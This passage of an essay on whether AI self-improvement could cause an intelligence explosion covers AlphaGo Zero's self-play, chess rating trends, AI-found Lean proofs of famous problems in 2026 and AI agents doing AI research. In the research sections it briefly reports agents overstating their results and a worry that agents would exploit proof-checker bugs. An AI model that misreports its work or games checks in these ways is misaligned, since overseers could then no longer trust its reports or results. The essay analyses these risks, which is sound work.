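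These histories count against the idea, which Bostrom took from Yudkowsky, that a steadily improving AI would cross the human range in perhaps a month. The time it takes to cross that range varies a lot between fields. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, but only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying images.

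### How self-play gets past the teacher

The original AlphaGo first trained on 30 million moves by expert players (World Economic Forum 2017). A program that only imitates experts is unlikely to become much better than they are, which is one way that Chalmers's extendible methods might stall. AlphaGo surpassed the experts by playing against itself.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that it received only the positions of the black and white stones and used one neural network, where earlier versions had used two. It learned by repeating these steps:

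1. The network starts with random settings. For any position, it gives a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulations. The network guides the search towards promising moves and judges the positions they lead to. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's own.
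3. The program plays both sides until the game ends. The rules decide who won, which gives the result, z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its forecast v gets closer to z and its move probabilities p get closer to π.
5. After a round of training, the new network plays against the best one so far. If it wins by a margin of 55%, it replaces the old network and generates the next batch of games.

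Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the quantity that step 4 reduces as

(z − v)² − π·log p,

plus a term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large. Suppose the network forecasts 0.2 for a player who goes on to win. The first part of the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the forecast for similar positions. The second part is smallest when p matches π, so the network learns to choose at a glance the moves that it previously needed a search to find.

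The network learns from its own play when given time to search, not from an expert, and that play improves whenever the network does. Plaat reports that search added about 2,000 Elo points to the finished AlphaGo Zero, which means odds of 100,000 to 1 of beating the same network without search. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games remain a useful test.

The individual steps can be small. A score of 55% corresponds to a lead of only 35 points. But thirty such steps add up to about 1,050 points, and the thirtieth version would have an expected score of 99.8% against the version it started from. (This assumes that the leads add up as the Elo formula implies. A program could instead learn to exploit its predecessor's particular weaknesses without improving against anyone else, which is why matches against other opponents matter.)

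After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after three days it defeated that version by 100 games to 0. The older version had taken several months to train and ran on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Zero ran on four. After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had also surpassed the version that beat Ke Jie.

AlphaGo Zero's gains shrank as it trained. DeepMind's charts put the version that played Lee Sedol at about 3,700 points, the version that played Ke Jie at about 4,800 and the finished AlphaGo Zero at just over 5,000. AlphaGo Zero passed the Lee Sedol version in three days and the Ke Jie version after another 18, then gained only a few hundred more points in the remaining 19 days. The system helped to train its successors and ran into diminishing returns, but it still finished far above the best humans. This was not full recursive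 self-improvement, because people had designed the learning method and it stayed the same throughout.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, training separately for each. In chess, it overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 chips generating the games. A single chip would have needed over two years to generate as many. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. This score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only 100 Elo points, but Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess.

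In a sense, a machine crossed the human range in less than a month, since AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess in an afternoon. But researchers had needed sixty years to develop the program and chips that could do this. The sixty years seem more relevant to predictions about AI in general, because nobody yet has a method that would train a machine to superhuman level in every field. If somebody found one, the training time would matter more.

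### Exponential computing power and steady gains

Thompson and colleagues collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs from the 1970s onward, and compared the programs' ratings with the computing power they used.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power per year | 38% | 95% |
| Average rating gain per year | 37.6 points | 84 points |
| Rating gain for ten times the computing power | 242 points | 246 points |
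| Share of the variation in ratings that computing power explains | 88% | 49% |

Computing power grew exponentially while ratings rose roughly in a straight line. On the chess trend, going from a beginner's rating of 800 to Carlsen's 2,882 takes about 400 million times as much computing power. Thorstad uses the same data as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

The contrast between exponential effort and steady gains depends partly on the scale. Elo points measure odds logarithmically, so the 242 points gained from ten times the computing power multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Returns still diminish, but this sounds much less discouraging than a steady gain in points, and neither odds nor Elo points are obviously the right measure of how good a player is.

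The figures probably also overstate hardware's contribution, because software improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer could have matched Kasparov. They also ran a stricter test, which compares changes in computing power with changes in rating instead of two rising trends. In that test, the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power falls to 209 points in Go and 93 in chess, where computing power explains only 3% of the variation. They defend their conclusion by pointing to experiments in which a system improved when engineers gave it more computing power. It is safer to say that hardware and software together produced the gains than to attribute 88% of them to hardware.

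Slow, fairly steady gains were enough to take chess programs past the best humans. The programs improved by about 40 rating points a year for decades, without an intelligence explosion. Human champions' ratings reflect how well people happen to play, not a limit of the game, so they were no barrier to further gains. The builders did not have to be as good as the machine either, since the engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov.

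Chess programs' ratings also continued to rise after a program beat Kasparov, the world champion, even though the cost of the hardware behind the best programs peaked around the time of the Kasparov matches and has fallen since. This is slight evidence against the idea that people would lose interest in improving machines once the machines had matched them.

The pace of these gains fits Chalmers's "within decades" better than Bostrom's "soon". In 1984 the best program on a Swedish rating list of personal-computer programs had 1,631 points, slightly more than an average player. Such programs had passed the best humans by 2005, 21 years later, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. A machine that started just below the champion would have needed much less time.

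A program that plays better chess is no better at designing chips or chess programs, so computer chess lacked Good's feedback loop. Its history therefore isn't evidence that an explosion can't happen elsewhere.

### What made games easy

Both games have fixed rules that the program can know completely, so a move that wins in training will also win in a tournament. A business plan or a treaty may not keep working, because competitors and governments can change the rules in response. Learning did not carry over even between the two games. Plaat points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, although the same method can train a network for either.

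Practice was also fast. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in batches of 25,000, and the network that played each new batch had learned from earlier batches. Fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, don't allow practice on this scale.

Finally, the rules of chess and Go determine unambiguously who has won, even when the play is better than any human could judge. This is the hardest condition to meet elsewhere. Software can check some mathematical proofs automatically, but no such test exists for a wise policy or a good novel. If people have to score the answers, the machine may learn to produce whatever they rate highly, and once it is better than the judges, their scores may no longer show which of its answers are best.

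## Language models and mathematics

Outside games, mathematics is the clearest case where a program can check whether an answer is right. The best AI systems for mathematics are now language models. One might expect them to have stopped at human level, because developers train them to predict human writing, and a perfect imitation of human writing would be no better than the original.

### Predicting what people write

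In the first stage of training, developers show the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model to make the word that really came next more likely. If the model gave that word a probability of p, its error is

−ln p,

so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Over a very large amount of text, the average error is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. If half of all writers get a certain sum wrong, the ideal predictor also gets it wrong half the time.

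*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason one might not expect such a model to outperform the people it learned from. Chalmers's extendible methods could stall for the same reason.

One reply, which Yudkowsky made in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose an author picks the primes 89 and 97, multiplies them and prints "8,633 = 89 × 97". The author only had to multiply, but the model is given 8,633 first and has to find its factors. Similarly, a chemist reports a result after a year in the laboratory, while the model has to predict it from the description of the experiment.

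He is right that this kind of training has no ceiling at human level. But a model doesn't acquire every skill that would reduce its error. If it can't factor a large number, it can spread its probability over plausible answers and continue predicting the text that follows. And when somebody asks for a proof, the most likely continuation is still the proof a person would have written, even if the model could find a better one.

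### Averaging out mistakes

Another reply is that people make different mistakes, which can cancel out. Suppose that in a chess position, weak players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose equally among three bad moves. A model that imitated them exactly would also find it 40% of the time. But developers can make the model favour its more likely choices by lowering the temperature, T, a setting that replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T).

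| Temperature | Best move | Each bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

Sampling from the model at a low temperature is in effect taking a vote among the players it learned from. Each player finds the best move less than half the time, but the move with the most votes is nearly always the best one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on written records of online chess games. The players in the games were rated up to 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for a second and 1,500 for a third. The researchers ran each model at several temperatures and estimated its rating from games against Stockfish. With the temperature close to zero, the first two models played at about 1,500. That put the first model about 500 points above the strongest player it had learned from, so it would be expected to score about 95% against that player. The models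 played worse at higher temperatures.

The third model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its less varied training games. Stronger players agree more often about what to play, so voting corrects fewer mistakes. Voting can also make the model play worse. If half the players in the example above had fallen into the same trap, the model would fall into it every time at a low temperature.

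This condition matters for going beyond human level, because an AI that surpasses the best people has to correct the mistakes they share. Averaging can explain how a model outperforms a group of mediocre players, but it is much less likely to explain how one outperforms the best mathematicians, since a vote among people who can't prove a theorem is unlikely to produce a proof.

### Training on answers that a program can check

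AI companies have since added a second stage of training, called reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. A typical version works like this:

1. Developers give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation, a piece of code or a theorem.
2. The model writes many attempts, including its reasoning.
3. The program marks each attempt right or wrong.
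4. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely.

One common method marks each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the average mark for that problem to get a score. If 2 attempts out of 16 are right, the average is 1/8, so each right attempt scores +7/8 and each wrong one −1/8. A rare success therefore has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve occasionally. As the model improves, it can solve harder ones.

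Human examples no longer limit the model, because the program never compares an attempt with a human solution. The program marks a method that works as correct, even if no person has thought of it. The rules of Go played the same role when AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself.

Marking a numerical answer usually requires knowing the number already, but a proof can be checked even if nobody has proved the theorem before. Lean, a proof assistant dating from 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026), lets people write mathematics as code. It checks whether each step follows logically from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). A person only has to state the theorem correctly, so the supply of problems isn't limited to those that people have already solved.

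The checker also has to be sound, or the model may learn to fool it. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good in 2026 at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an agent do this unless asked, but he wrote a new checker with a formal proof of its reliability.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives some evidence that checking works. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), he noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had not survived scrutiny.

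### From test questions to open problems

In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow dreamed of an AI system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them, and thought it was a long way off. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years.

One measure of the change is FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems from Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems and worked out the answers, and a program checks the model's answers against theirs. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 5% on the hardest level, Tier 4, when that level launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. This rise took fourteen months, while chess programs took about half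 a century to cross the human range. However, the models were already well above an ordinary person in mathematics when the rise began.

The same month, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for a flowing liquid can break down after a smooth start. People were also close to a solution and might have found one soon anyway. Hours before OpenAI's solution, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun.

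That explanation is harder to believe when hundreds of problems are solved at once. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Most came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). So people chose the problems and the AI did nearly all the rest. But Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it attempted, so it failed on more than 3,000.

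#### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude and released on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. As Aaronson puts it, the hypothesis is that, for every n, the number of primes up to n is very close to what we would get if each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error not much larger than √n. For n = 1,000,000, those chances add up to about 78,627. The true number of primes is 78,498, so the error is 129, well below √n, which is 1,000.

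The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

Alpöge did much of the work. By his own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, says in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that the work took months of expert guidance and that current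 AI could not have done it alone.

Marcus is probably right about this proof. When Claude was asked in August to settle the hypothesis, it produced a different result about Riemann's zeta function, but not a proof. Alpöge had not proved the hypothesis alone either, nor had anyone else in 167 years. The proof shows that an expert with an AI can do what no expert had done without one, but it doesn't by itself show that the AI is better than the expert.

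#### VP ≠ VNP

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. This problem asks how hard it is to compute a quantity called the permanent. Take a square grid of numbers, choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, and multiply them. The permanent is the sum of these products over every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d,

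determinant = ad − bc, and permanent = ad + bc.

A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such products. For the determinant, the minus signs allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand operations. VP ≠ VNP says that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication, so that the number of operations must eventually exceed any fixed power of n, the number of rows. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations is at least

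2^(k(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(k(log n)^(1/3)),

where k is a constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing, so it passes any fixed number, but it grows very slowly. If k were 1, the exponent would be 2 for a grid with 256 rows and only 10 for one with 2^1000 rows. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, so a large gap remains.

People posed the problem in the 1970s, and people invented the tools that the proofs use. But one prominent human programme for solving it relied on algebraic geometry, and Fortnow says Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. Both proofs end with diagonalization, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls "the oldest trick in the book". Many experts were trying something else, which counts against the idea that the models can only imitate what experts would do.

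#### The cheapest network

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, such as the layout that connects a group of towns with the least cable. For decades, researchers had wanted a method that was certain to find it in time proportional to the size of the network. Also on 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual help from people. The three researchers checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

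This is better evidence about the AI's own ability than the Riemann proof, because people contributed little to the ideas. Specialists had also tried hard to solve the problem. Aaronson says his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent roughly two years on it. The new method changes little in practice, because the best earlier one was slower by a factor of less than five for any network that could physically exist.

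#### Superhuman at what?

In *Every call*, another post from that month, Aaronson (2026) refers to "newly superhuman AI mathematicians". This is fair for the problems they have solved, even by the collective standard, because the whole profession had worked on some of those problems for decades without success. But the AI relied heavily on the profession's earlier work. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

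It is less clear that AI is better than the best mathematicians at mathematics as a whole. Mathematicians also develop theories, explain ideas and decide what is worth proving, and a count of solved problems doesn't measure that work. The failures in October don't settle the question, since mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either.

### What an answer key can't measure

FrontierMath's hardest level stopped being informative at about the time AI began to solve open problems. Any test with a human answer key eventually has this problem, because a model that knows exactly what the question writers know gets full marks, and a model that knows far more can't score higher. If the key contains mistakes, the better model can even score lower. For example, if 4 out of 100 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96, while one that gives the same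 answers as the writers scores 100.

A real example recently came from computer science. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, and researchers have wanted to know ω since the late 1960s. The method taught in schools gives 3. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often said they were extremely confident that ω was 2. In November, OpenAI released an AI proof that ω is exactly 9/4. If those colleagues had written a test a year earlier, it would have marked the correct answer wrong.

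The questions in a test like FrontierMath come from many branches of mathematics, and presumably no single mathematician could answer nearly all of them. A model that got full marks would therefore have greater breadth than any individual, but the score couldn't show that it was better than the specialist who wrote each question.

To measure more than this, a test needs a standard that doesn't come from people's answers. Open problems with checkable proofs provide one, and so do optimisation problems. If the task is to plan delivery routes, a cheaper plan is better whoever finds it. A solver can also prove a lower bound, which is a cost that no plan can go below. If the best plan so far costs 105 and the lower bound is 100, another plan can save at most 5. If the two numbers are equal, no cheaper plan exists.

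In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Dmitry Rybin (2026) tested a single AI agent on problems of this kind, including ten that nine years of work on commercial software had failed to settle. Rybin reports that within an hour the agent did better than all human-designed software. People wrote that software over many years, and it is far better at such problems than an unaided person.

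### Where checks are slow or missing

Rybin also describes a less successful case. He asked the agent to train a small image-recognition network, defining the task as minimising a particular measure of error on the training images. The agent made progress on that measure, and the network labelled every training image correctly. But it was right on only 70% of new images, compared with 85% for an ordinary network, because the measure didn't capture how well the network would do on images it hadn't been trained on. This is a familiar risk when developers have to replace their actual goal with something a program can score.

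The October proofs may show the same pattern within mathematics. Lean checks whether a proof is valid but not whether anyone can follow it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Moshkovitz on one of these proofs, which settled a conjecture she had worked on for years. She found it so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and it contained irrelevant citations and a construction she called "alien craziness". The Riemann proof came with no readable paper. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, but in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that he later called this a joke and that the real figure is about 60,000.

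So the same systems were superhuman at finding proofs but poor at explaining them. One likely reason is that a program can check whether a proof is correct but not whether it is well explained. But nobody may have tried very hard to train the systems to explain proofs, and Alpöge said he had made no effort to keep his proof short.

In other fields a check exists but takes too long. Suppose a model needs 10,000 marked attempts to learn a skill. If a program can mark one attempt a second, the marking takes less than three hours. If each attempt is a business strategy that takes a year to succeed or fail, and a hundred companies are willing to try one at the same time, the marking takes a hundred years. A simulation would be faster, but the model would learn what works in the simulation, which may not work in practice.

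Theoretical physics falls somewhere in between. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a theory of quantum gravity that he had developed over months with help from GPT-6 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that physicists are divided over whether the theory works. A program could in principle check its mathematics, but finding out whether nature behaves as it describes would take experiments, which nobody can certify in a day.

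Skills that a model learns from checkable problems may transfer to problems that can't be checked. A model that has learned to look for mistakes in its proofs might also look for mistakes in a legal argument, and people become good lawyers without a program to mark their work. Experiments would have to show how much transfers, but the unreadable proofs suggest that not everything does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky is especially worried that this includes making better AI. Testable tasks are a large class, but they leave out most of politics and much of management.

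### Choosing the questions

People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, most of them decades earlier. A good question is valuable partly for what mathematicians learn while trying to answer it, and no program can score that in advance. Moshkovitz suggests that mathematics could become heavenly for people with creative ideas, because AI would help them check and carry out those ideas. In that future, people would still decide what to investigate.

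Fortnow thinks people will also have to supply some of the techniques. The largest open problem left is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly find every kind of answer that it can quickly check. One example from Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Fortnow believes settling the problem will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He knows the problem as well as anyone, but he also says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

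There is a little evidence that AI can recognise an interesting result that nobody asked for. The August paper on the zeta function, which lists Claude as its author, credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of the request to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude volunteered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians then worked out how it related to earlier research.

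Noticing a useful by-product is only a small part of choosing good questions, and the rest of that skill would be hard to test. When Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, he wrote that he had set aside the search for a proof because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose. Mathematicians took decades to learn how much depended on the hypothesis. If an AI posed an equally good question today, they might need just as long to recognize how good it was.

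## AI systems doing AI research

The fast versions of the argument depend on a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. Chess programs never took part in such a loop, and proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make the next model any better. The loop has three requirements:

1. AI must do the work that improves AI, including whichever part of that work holds up the rest.
2. The gains must carry over to the next system, so that it is better at AI research than the system that helped to build it.
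3. Each round must bring enough improvement to drive another.

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of AI progress to keep rising, and a company could automate many research tasks without meeting that requirement. Suppose its models gain 10 points a year on some test, and AI then takes over all the programming, which doubles the pace to 20 points a year. Unless the better models speed up research further, the pace will still be 20 points a year a decade later.

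### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers now hand much of their work to agents, which are AI systems that write code, run it and act on the results. When given tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) puts their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

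*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) had explained how OpenAI makes such estimates. An AI classifier searches the agents' work for evidence of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain.

If the November estimate also leaves out tasks with unclear outcomes, the true success rate could be very different from the published one. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 322 clearly succeed, 378 clearly fail and 300 are unclear. The published rate would be 322 out of 700, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The rate also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. It will rise as researchers learn what agents are good at, even if the agents don't improve, and it will fall if researchers choose more ambitious tasks.

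The rise since March is still important, because small changes in reliability can save a lot of time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. With a success rate of p, the average time saved is

3p − 0.5 hours.

The saving is about 11 minutes at a 23% success rate and about 53 minutes at 46%. So doubling the success rate more than quadruples the saving, provided the person can recognise a failure when checking.

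These figures support the first requirement for part of the work. They cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't show that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. In September, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expected overall progress to be slower than its measures of activity suggested, because the work hardest to automate would take up a growing share of researchers' time.

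The volume of work is growing quickly too. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was then using over $600 of AI a day at list prices, which rose to $2,400 by the November report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports spending of up to $23,000 a day. But spending measures how much AI the researchers use, and some of it may go on experiments nobody would have thought worth a person's time.

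### Inventing a training method

Monitoring a training run is useful, but the loop also requires inventing better training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which Epoch AI asked models to find a new training method that improved performance as much as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper describing it, so they couldn't recall the answer.

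The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. This suggests that having the idea wasn't the only difficulty, but because they knew of the method, their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it.

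The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. This would be a serious problem for a loop with few people in it. If a system adopts ten changes that its predecessor reported as improvements, and only two of them work, it will improve much less than expected. People can catch such errors by repeating the experiments, but that checking then becomes one of the slow steps in the loop.

The test counts against the first requirement, but it covers only one method and a few models. It will also become outdated unusually fast, because it no longer measures invention once a model's training data include the human method. Epoch AI then needs another recent discovery that the model hasn't seen.

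### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

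The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, though their instructions encouraged them to use it.

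The agents had plenty of warning that the papers were poor. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds, and their self-review never recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched those the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So the AI reviewers could recognise many of the faults, but the agents didn't know how to fix them. More speed would have done little to help an agent that had stopped looking for a better approach.

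Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same failures, so it is less likely that the first set-up caused them. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would have less dramatic effects than many people expect. But the reviewers were confident in their low scores, and two papers that also broke the conference's length limits were probably not close to being accepted.

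Agents do much better at research when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model, and at using weak models to train stronger ones. They also list the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the system keeps versions that score well on programming tests. This is a small-scale self-improvement loop, though parts of the search process stay fixed, as the learning method did in AlphaGo Zero.

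Newer models may have overcome some of these failures, since none of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, which supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree result in November. But METR found a similar weakness that month in tests described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Human researchers also have many useless ideas, but a laboratory couldn't leave its research to an AI that never had a good one.

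METR's other results suggest that such failures may not last. Its original measurements showed that the length of the tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long people took to do them, was doubling every four months. At that rate, a limit of three hours would become 24 hours after one year and 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks, after two. The trend comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers, so it may not apply to choosing a research direction.

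### How much faster is research overall?

Tests of single tasks can't measure how much faster a whole laboratory is working. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt to measure that directly. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

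The public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test scores into one number. The estimates below come from METR, as reported in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
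|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump with no lasting change of pace could explain the results of the public models alone, and that including Anthropic's internal models makes the acceleration much clearer.

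METR also guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR thinks other causes probably played a part in late 2025. The estimate of 1.9 therefore deserves more weight than the 80%. Both figures concern only one company. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting site, the documentation for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

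Still, the measurement is the best evidence for the loop so far. It covers the models the research produced, so unlike a count of completed tasks, it bears on the second requirement. (The clearest single example of AI helping to build a model is less impressive. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model.) The doubling also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

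### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve because developers find better methods and train with more computing power. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while computing power grows as before, better methods must contribute three units, so researchers have to find them three times as fast. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the original progress, researchers would have to find them two and a half times as fast.

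Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two are equally important, and multiplying labour by some factor speeds up discovery by only the square root of that factor. Speeding up discovery by 2.5 to 3 times therefore takes about six to nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones more quickly, so Cotra's rough estimate is that labour has to rise about ten times. A company whose researchers worked ten times as fast could therefore progress only twice as fast.

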